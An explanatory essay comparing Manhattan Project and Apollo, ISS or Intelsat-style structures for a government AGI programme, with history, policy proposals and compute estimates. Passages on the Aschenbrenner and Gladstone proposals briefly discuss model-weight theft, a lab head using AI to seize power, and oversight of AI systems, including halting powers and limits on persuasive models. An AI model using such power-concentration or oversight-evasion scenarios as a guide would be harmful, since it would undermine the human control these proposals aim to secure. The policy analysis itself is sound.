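# Apollo- and ISS-style consortia versus a Manhattan Project for advanced AI

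## The two ways of organising a large AI programme

Private companies build today's most capable AI systems. Researchers, officials and advisers have proposed a larger role for the state, up to a public programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Most of these proposals are modelled on past programmes. Some follow the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the US Army directed the building of the first atomic bombs. Others follow shared undertakings: Apollo, which first put Americans on the Moon in 1969; the International Space Station (ISS), which American, Russian, European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies assembled in orbit from 1998; or Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s.

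In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that Apollo was the better model because it drew on the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project was narrow. These labels are imprecise, though. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage used the phrase "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but doubted he would keep it. He thought "Manhattan Project for AI" could also mean various things.

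The goal also varies. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans on essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A later Forethought note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also requires the AI to do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans, at every level of expertise.

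### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the computing power used to train and run the models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the input governments can most easily get hold of. Anyone can copy data and code, but chips are physical goods, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of their production. Two of these firms are outside the United States: TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

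The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard account of the stages of developing an advanced AI model. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. Pre-training comes next and uses the most raw data. A model is a network of connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. Computers run through billions or trillions of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model errs. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some labs own the data centres that house the chips, and others rent.

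Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving, which post-training then shapes. Developers train the model further on selected examples, and they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, using human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification. Some tests check for dangerous abilities. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Post-training needs less compute but more labour than pre-training. Post-training and letting models compute for longer before they answer have both become larger sources of progress.

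Before release, developers combine the model with an interface, filters and tools such as web search. They may keep the system for their own staff, sell access to it over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot recall them.

A shared programme is conceivable because different organisations sometimes carry out different stages. But every stage after data collection works on, or with, the same weights. A country that builds one module of a space station holds only that module, whereas a partner that holds the finished weights has the whole model and can copy it at almost no cost. Even if the weights are kept secure, outsiders can gain some of the model's abilities through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads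 abilities beyond the lab that paid for them, but it cannot push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to start from.

### Who makes them in late 2026

The leading models come from a few US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese labs some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on a common index of model capability. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best model with public weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American model with public weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

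Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in the spring of 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. So the lag depends on the skill, and it seems to be longest in one of the areas that governments worry about most. All the index figures compare released models, and labs on either side may have stronger ones in private.

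The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government or international organisation is publicly known to run a leading AI lab. A government that wanted a Manhattan Project or an Apollo programme for AI would therefore have to start with the private firms that own the chips and employ the researchers.

### Single project, consortium, and five questions

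Here, a single project is one organisation under one chain of command that does all the frontier AI development in its territory. A consortium is a programme in which several companies, countries or both keep their separate identities and contribute parts, money or users under agreed rules. Each term combines at least five choices that a government could make separately.

Large AI programmes can differ in how many governments sponsor them. Forethought calls an AGI project international if several governments sponsor it and meaningfully oversee it. The governments need not have equal shares, and Forethought's own proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes. Even the Manhattan Project had more than one sponsor. Bostrom describes it as a collaboration between the United States and Britain, with a more limited role for Canada, under written agreements between Roosevelt and Churchill.

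The number of organisations that do the building doesn't depend on the number of governments involved, since one government can hire thousands of firms and ten governments can hire one. Bostrom's plan, in which AGI companies stay privately owned and sell shares across the world, has a version with one company and a version with several, and he doesn't favour either. Heavy state involvement doesn't decide the number either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a government can work closely with AI developers through defence contracts or public-private partnerships and still leave several of them in operation.

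A programme can keep its existence, its methods or only its results secret. An AI programme might well publish its safety tests while keeping its weights secret. Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data, while armed forces set up classified satellite systems. The first two questions affect secrecy, because each extra country or firm adds people who could leak. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep its models safe from theft.

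The two approaches also differ in whether the product is one object or many parts, and AI does not fit neatly into either category. The finished weights are one object, more like a bomb than a space station, but the programme around them divides more easily, into chips, data centres, data, testing and the products that companies build on top. Forethought's 2024 essay sketches a central project that does only pre-training and safety tests, then shares models close to its best with many companies, which fine-tune and sell them. Its 2026 note proposes dividing the weights too, if that proves technically feasible. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

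The last question is whether the programme forbids rivals. An exclusive mandate is a rule that only one body may train models above a set level. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) notes that international proposals generally include one, requiring all frontier development to happen inside the project. Bostrom observes that none of the usual models, whether the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, would stop rivals by itself. A mandate applies only where the law behind it does, so the United States could license one developer and outlaw the rest at home, but abroad it would need treaties, diplomatic pressure or its influence over the supply of chips.

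The four historical programmes answer the five questions like this:

| Programme | Sponsoring governments | Who built it | Secrecy | Product | Rivals forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | United States, with Britain and a smaller Canadian part | Laboratories and industrial contractors under Army command | Very high; most workers did not know the purpose | One kind of weapon | Not abroad; the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 |
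| Apollo | United States | NASA and thousands of contractors | Mostly public | Many parts for one rocket and spacecraft | No; the Soviet Union had its own lunar programme |
| International Space Station | 15 countries, through five space agencies | Each agency, with its own contractors | Mostly public | Modules and equipment from each partner | No; China has its own station |
| Intelsat | The United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia at first; many more later | Companies that won competitive contracts, with the US firm COMSAT as manager | Technical data open to members | A shared satellite network, with ground stations that members could own | Regional rivals at first, later allowed under a procedure; a Soviet-led system began in 1971 |

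"Apollo and ISS" covers two different models. Apollo was one country's programme and involved many companies, while the space station involved many countries, so an argument for one model does not carry over to the other. An Apollo for AI would be a national programme with AI labs, chipmakers and universities as contractors, and Washington could begin it without asking other governments. An ISS for AI would need an agreement between governments, and each would have to contribute something the others wanted.

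Apollo is closer to the Manhattan Project than the usual contrast implies. In both, one American agency gave the orders and many contractors did the work. Apollo counts as a consortium here because its companies kept their identity and supplied parts under contract, but NASA's authority over them makes it a borderline case. The two programmes differ most clearly in the secrecy column.

Modern designs mix features of the two models even more freely. Forethought's 2026 proposal is a consortium, with nine founding countries. Those countries would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI, guard the weights very closely, and ban frontier training runs outside the project. Its secrecy and treatment of rivals are closer to what people usually mean by a Manhattan Project.

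### What depends on the choice

The structure affects how hard developers race (cutting time or safety work to reach a capability before a rival does), how well they can protect their weights, and how many people control the most capable AI. Merging the Western labs would end the competition between them, but it might speed up or slow down the race with China. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend but would attract more determined thieves, and it would leave fewer independent experts able to notice an abuse of power. A consortium can spread cost and control across its members, but they must then agree on decisions and trust one another with secrets. Either structure takes time to set up. Intelsat needed two years to get from an act of Congress to a signed agreement, which is longer than the roughly three months by which the best Chinese open-weight model trails the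 American frontier.

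## The Manhattan Project: one weapon under one command

Even the Manhattan Project took almost three years to become a single project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably pursuing them. Roosevelt set up a committee that October. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy, puts the government's first outlay at $6,000. Through 1940 university laboratories did most of the research, largely with money from private foundations.

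Work on the bomb sped up after a British committee, codenamed MAUD, estimated in July 1941 that one could be ready in about two years. By its estimate, ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. The US Army took over the construction work in the summer of 1942, and on 17 September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole effort. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, less than three years after his appointment.

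### One commander, many organisations

Groves answered to a small committee with members from the Army, the Navy and the government's wartime science office. Many organizations did the work under him. Los Alamos, a remote laboratory in New Mexico under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Universities continued their research, and companies built and ran the plants. The chemical firm DuPont took on the plutonium work for its costs plus one dollar, offered the government all the patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. Even Los Alamos stayed civilian, because leading scientists refused to work as Army officers.

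The hardest task was getting the explosive material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders could not choose among four candidate methods, so they recommended all four. One pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through more easily. Another bent a stream of charged uranium atoms with magnets, and a third spun the gas in centrifuges. The fourth made plutonium in a nuclear reactor, which avoided the need to separate uranium.

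In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and decided to take the remaining methods straight to full-scale production. They were racing, and built the gas plant before anyone had made a good enough barrier for it. The magnetic plant leaked and short-circuited so badly that Groves shut down its first unit in December 1943. No single uranium process was sufficient, so engineers fed the output of one plant into the next. A single command can therefore pursue several methods at once, at least when money is hardly a limit.

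One of the processes for separating uranium came from outside the project. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb effort, but a Navy physicist, Philip Abelson, kept working on a method that used heat, which the project's leaders had passed over. In April 1944, with the main plants in trouble, Oppenheimer told Groves about it. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a much larger version running at Oak Ridge, and by the following spring it was supplying the other plants. A strict ban on outside work would have ruled out this option. This is only one episode, though, and Groves could use Abelson's method so quickly because he controlled the site, the steam supply and the money.

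The contractors' independence helped too. Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944 and stopped within two days because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious, but the firm had installed spare fuel tubes, and the extra fuel in them overcame the xenon.

Having a single commander didn't guarantee central control of safety. The physicist Arthur Compton started building the world's first reactor under a sports ground in the middle of Chicago without telling Groves. When Groves found out, he and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that the experiment posed little danger.

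### What it cost, and who knew

Stine's (2009) study for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts the cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million for the years to 1944. In its peak year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. About 130,000 people worked on it at its height. Most of the money went on factories. Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, citing the historian Alex Wellerstein, gives Los Alamos only 4% of the total. These figures show how much a government at war would spend on untried processes, but not whether one command spent the money well, since nobody else was building the same thing at that scale.

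Very few people were in a position to object. Secretary of War Henry Stimson discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine describes as essentially a blank cheque. Harry Truman got his first long briefing on the project on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after becoming president. Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, but that same freedom is a problem for anyone worried about the concentration of power.

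### Why one command suited the bomb

The project had one clear goal, as Stine stresses, and one customer, the government that was paying. Martin and Halina add in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had settled most of the basic science before 1942. That left a huge engineering problem with an unmistakable test of success, which the project passed with the first explosion, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

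The scarcity of fissile material also favoured a single command. In 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much of it as previously estimated. By the end of the war the Oak Ridge works were using a seventh of the electricity generated in the country. Two rival bomb laboratories would have had to split a supply that was barely enough for one. The war also provided a deadline, nearly unlimited funds and a reason for scientists to leave their own research.

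These conditions explain why the structure worked for this weapon. They give much less support to a single project with an open-ended product and many customers, which is a common objection to copying the structure for AI.

### British and Canadian partners

Britain, the project's junior sponsor, had approved its own bomb programme, codenamed Tube Alloys, in August 1941, but could not spare the resources for it in wartime and looked to North America. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (Andrews, Andrews and Mason, 2021), security concerns about the team's many nationalities ruled out a British laboratory in the United States, so Britain and Canada opened one in Montreal. It worked on reactors that use heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. In December 1942 a graphite reactor succeeded in Chicago, which made heavy water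 less important to the Americans. That month the United States also stopped almost all cooperation with the British.

Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the breach at a meeting in Canada in August 1943. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) justifies pooling on grounds of cost, since it would be "an improvident use of war resources" to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Its main terms were:

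- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would pass information to third parties without mutual consent.
- The US president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any commercial benefits after the war.

A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. American and British scientists working on the same problem could exchange information fully. The committee would have to approve each arrangement for exchanging information on the design and operation of large plants.

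Britain and Canada had access to much of the project, but not all of it. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) places most of the British team at Los Alamos, the project's central laboratory. But according to *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026), Groves's compartmentalization kept them from seeing the whole project. The Americans also kept the chemistry for extracting plutonium secret, so the Montreal scientists had to work out their own. Canada's most important contribution was probably to the uranium supply. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012) describes how a refinery in Ontario processed uranium ore from Canada, the United States and the Belgian Congo.

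Britain exercised its right of consent. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945 the British representative agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Nobody can know whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

The partnership broke down within a year of the war's end. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the promise, and Stimson had to ask London for a photocopy. Truman signed a new pledge of "full and effective cooperation" with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945.

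By the following spring the two sides were arguing over what those words meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, reports Truman's view that they covered basic science and did not oblige the United States to help Britain build a plutonium plant. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, replied that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to American help. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Arneson identifies as the main restriction on sharing. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right of consent.

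Britain gained little lasting claim on the results from the ideas and people it contributed, and more from its stock of uranium ore. When Washington reopened talks in November 1947, four of its five aims concerned ore, including the surplus that had piled up in Britain. This is one case, and it rested on wartime promises between leaders, not a treaty. A partnership with firmer legal backing might hold better. But a country considering a junior role in someone else's AI project would have reason to ask what it will still control once the project has succeeded.

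### Secrecy and Soviet spies

Groves kept the sites apart and told people only what they needed for their work. Inside Los Alamos, though, Oppenheimer had won agreement that scientists could talk freely with one another.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, joined that circle. Gosling dates his spying for the Soviet Union from 1942 to 1949. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin reacted calmly. His intelligence service had known about the project since the summer of 1942.

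Compartments did limit some of the damage. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, gave the Soviets a sample of uranium-233, but Andrews and colleagues judge the leaks from Canada less valuable because the laboratory was remote from bomb design. Secrecy failed worst at the centre, where people had to know a great deal to do their work. Fuchs arrived through a foreign partner but Hall did not, so it is also hard to blame the failure on foreign partners alone.

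How much the spies mattered is less certain. *The atomic bomb* (2026) concludes that Fuchs's information sped up the Soviet programme, which tested its first bomb in 1949. But in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran America's wartime science, had predicted that America's lead would last no more than three or four years. Even with the stolen information, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and factories, whereas a thief who copied a finished AI model would skip most of the equivalent work.

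### The German threat ended and the work went on

The project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after that fear had ended. Germany had decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Allies only became confident of this in late 1944, through Alsos, an intelligence mission that investigated German nuclear research in Europe. By then the planners were already thinking about Japan. In August 1944, Groves and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, accepted that Germany might surrender before a bomb was ready. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill wrote that the bomb might "perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against the Japanese.

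Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because the German danger had passed. Almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, and the first test followed ten weeks later.

The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence than it looks that a single project cannot stop once it has momentum. The United States was still at war, and many planners expected the fighting against Japan to last into 1946. Britain could have objected but agreed to continue. Still, the original reason for the project had disappeared, and its leaders never had to defend a new one to Congress or the public.

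Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to reopen the question. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard among its members, warned that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area would make an arms race inevitable. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, disagreed, doubting that any demonstration would lead Japan to surrender. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, sided with the panel.

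Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman, which 70 scientists signed in July. They asked that the United States not use the atomic bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender and refused them, and that Truman make the decision himself. Szilard sent the petition through the project's channels, and it did not reach Truman before Hiroshima.

Stimson and Marshall issued the order to bomb on 25 July. The Allies published their terms the next day, and Japan rejected them on 29 July. In a sense, this met part of the petition's condition, but the order came first, and the terms mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor's future.

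Martin and Halina take the episode as a sign that technical experts have little say over how others use what they build. That seems right for a secret wartime project. The signatories could not go to Congress or the newspapers without breaking secrecy, and there was no second American bomb laboratory whose staff might have backed them. However, the scientists were divided, so the government was not overruling a settled expert view.

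## Proposals for a US Manhattan Project to build AGI

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for AI for years before June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long online essay, *Situational Awareness*. He had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security, and the company had dismissed him earlier that year, allegedly for leaking information. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted the essay to alert the American elite to AI as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the Soviet Union in 1946. He now runs a hedge fund, so he may profit if investors come to share his forecasts. Others have since proposed their own versions of the project, which differ noticeably.

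### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after AGI. He presents his main claim as a forecast, and says he would almost never favour heavy state involvement in an industry. He argues that governments tend to ignore a growing threat and then react all at once. In March 2020, the United States went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it. He expects a similar turn on AI after a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or after the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs.

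In Aschenbrenner's account, the labs might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a single joint venture with the cloud companies and the state, so the government wouldn't necessarily nationalise anything. The Defense Department would then deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner concedes that this is an unusually large private role in something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

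His main reason is security. He doubts that a private company could protect its model weights from Chinese intelligence if stealing them became China's top priority. Protecting them would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and physical protection for the data centres, and he thinks only the government can supply all of this. He thinks this argument alone would justify the project.

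He also objects to leaving a chief executive in command of superintelligence. Once AI had replaced most of a lab's staff, its head could attempt a coup without anyone else's cooperation. The US military could seize power too, but courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. He says the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested.

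The safety argument is weaker. Competing labs might rush through the most dangerous stage, whereas a merged project could use some of its lead to be cautious. Aschenbrenner imagines a commander deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements are ambiguous. The commander also receives intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A merger would let one person order the pause, but it wouldn't remove the pressure from China. Aschenbrenner also admits he isn't confident that a government would handle such decisions well.

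The project would have two groups of partners. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join a close alliance like the one in the Quebec Agreement, though that agreement is an awkward precedent to offer an ally because Britain lost its rights under it. Other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain. To avoid the wartime project's secrecy towards Congress, the Senate would confirm the key officials. Once the danger had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it drew on its bomber work to build the 707 airliner.

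He expects the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. That forecast could still prove right, but as of December 2026 there is little sign of the merger, and the leading American labs are still separate, competing companies.

### The Commission's contracts and priority rating

The first of the 32 recommendations in the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 annual report was for a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk reports that the Commission used AGI to mean systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, a higher bar than doing economically useful work.

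The Commission wanted Congress to give the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress funds most programmes a year at a time, which is a poor basis for asking a company to build a data centre. The Commission also wanted Congress to provide a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses for urgent orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, so the project would get priority for scarce chips or electrical equipment.

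Neither tool would merge the labs or put them under one command. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He also mentioned Apollo. Despite its name, the proposal would suit a consortium at least as well as a single project.

The Commission made a weak case for urgency. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's report as calling the United States and China "neck and neck", but that sentence is about critical and emerging technologies in general and says the leader varies by technology. The report also did not include a specific funding plan.

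The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also used the label loosely. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* recommended several "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts like the Manhattan Project, with strategy teams to support them.

### Gladstone's plan for a superintelligence project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is the fullest account of how such a project might run. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They do not go as far as saying that the United States must start a project, and many of their recommendations would apply without one.

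"America's Superintelligence Project", a report by Gladstone AI, is mostly about security. Its researchers toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who identified a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that would put the $2 billion site out of action. The site's own security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The equipment is also a weak point. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the small chips that manage servers even when the servers are switched off, and most electrical substations contain Chinese parts. Outsiders can't check much of this, because many passages are blacked out and most of the sources are anonymous.

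If Harris and Harris are right, a merger alone would solve little, because a government project that used the same chips, electrical transformers and buildings would have the same weaknesses, and replacing the suppliers would take years. They also rule out keeping the project's existence secret. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence data centre would use too much energy to hide. Spreading it over several states wouldn't help, because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable.

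They would therefore have the United States secure its labs before speeding up its research. Until then, in their view, faster American progress helps China at least as much as it helps America. The project would also try to delay China's AI programme, which would risk escalation.

The Department of Energy would probably own the project, given its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside the government, thought the government would run it poorly day to day. Harris and Harris would leave that work to the labs and have officials supervise security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command. Private investors would pay to develop more capable models and receive profits from any that the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay for security,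 control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

For oversight, Harris and Harris looked to nuclear weapons, where specialists have long had to balance speed, secrecy and democratic accountability. They want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because labs now filter what they tell officials. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, the power to halt development, and a rule that no staff member may use a very persuasive model alone. The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a nuclear crew has only a few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to launch, while a person can ask an AI system for almost anything. Harris and Harris acknowledge that nobody has designed oversight for such a project. Security would keep the controlling group small, which they call a recipe for the worst kind of corruption.

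### How much compute the money would buy

In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far a national project could push the size of a training run. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assumed that the government would pool private computing resources and spend a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes in their peak years. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% comes to about $122 billion a year today. NASA's 0.8% at the height of Apollo comes to about $244 billion, and this larger figure is the one behind their estimate. The calculation goes as follows:

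1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware.
2. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so the three years count as 1 + 1.3 + 1.69, or about four years at the starting price. That makes the hardware budget worth about $780 billion.
3. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. At that rate the money buys about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
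4. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their maximum speed. A less precise number format then doubles the output.

The result is a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho describe this as about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and around two years ahead of schedule. But they put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes the run closer to 5,700 times its size. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 is nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would buy half as much computing as the Apollo-size one, enough for a run about 2,800 times the size of GPT-4.

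A second estimate, based on Nvidia's chip sales, gave a similar figure. If those sales kept growing on trend and most of the American share went to one project, that project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Private companies were therefore already on course to buy roughly the hardware that the Apollo-size budget would pay for, and a national project would mainly change who controlled it.

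Power looked manageable because developers had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average consumption of 5.7. Berg and Ho are more cautious about the time needed to prepare a very large run, since developers need smaller trial runs first and can't do them all at once. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, so their estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

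### The estimate against spending in 2026

Private spending has since passed both budgets. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, about six times the Manhattan-size budget and three times the Apollo-size one.

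The comparison somewhat overstates how much any one company spends on developing AI, because capital spending includes things other than AI, much of the AI hardware serves customers instead of training new models, and the total is split among four companies. Even so, lack of money is no longer a good reason for the state to step in.

Bigger training runs are also a less obvious goal than they were in 2025. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's hypothetical run would be more than 1,000 times larger. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research,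 because researchers need it to test ideas. A project that put all its chips into one enormous run might therefore use them badly.

### What a state could still add

Pooling chips and methods is the clearest thing a Manhattan Project would add. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring its progress forward by about a year, even without extra electrical power. They don't count the value of pooling methods. If most progress now comes from better algorithms, letting researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google see one another's unpublished work might help more than combining their chips, though nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

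The state can also speed up construction. The Defense Production Act lets it put a project's orders ahead of others, much as the wartime bomb project's "AAA" rating did. Berg and Ho think the state could also requisition electricity from existing plants. Jacob Helberg, another member of the Commission, suggested easing the rules for building data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes a role for the Army like the one it had in the 1940s, when it built and guarded the sites where scientists worked. Intelligence agencies could warn labs about spies and help vet their staff.

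Of these, only pooling requires a merger. The government could give permits, power and protection to several competing companies at once, and the Commission's tools would also work with several companies. So the case for a single project depends mainly on the benefits of pooling and on Aschenbrenner's arguments about security and command.

### Whether AGI is ready for a crash programme

John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that a crash programme only makes sense once its managers know what to spend the money on. They observe that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. The basic science wasn't ready, and nobody could yet divide the work into engineering problems.

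They call the period when money can buy rapid progress the "runway". A field reaches it when the remaining problem has enough "surface area", meaning that many people can work on different parts of it at the same time. Levin and Maas list six signs:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems that together would lead to AGI.
- They know how performance grows with compute, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on capital than on rare insights.
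- There are several ways around each likely obstacle.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed companies and governments act as if the goal is near.

In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached this stage. No lab had even a few billion dollars a year, which they took as evidence that no one could make a convincing case for a sprint. They estimated that a sprint would cost around $80 billion a year, which they considered effectively beyond the private sector.

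By their last sign, AI research has reached the runway, since companies now spend several times that amount. But investors can misjudge how close a goal is, as Levin and Maas think the US defence research agency DARPA did when it spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence from 1983 to 1993. Kaplan's account also complicates the third sign, because better algorithms depend on ideas, and adding researchers doesn't reliably produce proportionally more ideas. The objection is still much weaker than it was in 2020. But the conditions that would make a state sprint worthwhile have also attracted private money, so the government would be joining a sprint already under way.

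Levin and Maas were more worried about what governments would do once they believed they could sprint to AGI. Each would assume that its rivals could too, and might start early just in case. This could happen even if none of them wanted AGI for conquest, and even if they were wrong about how close it was.

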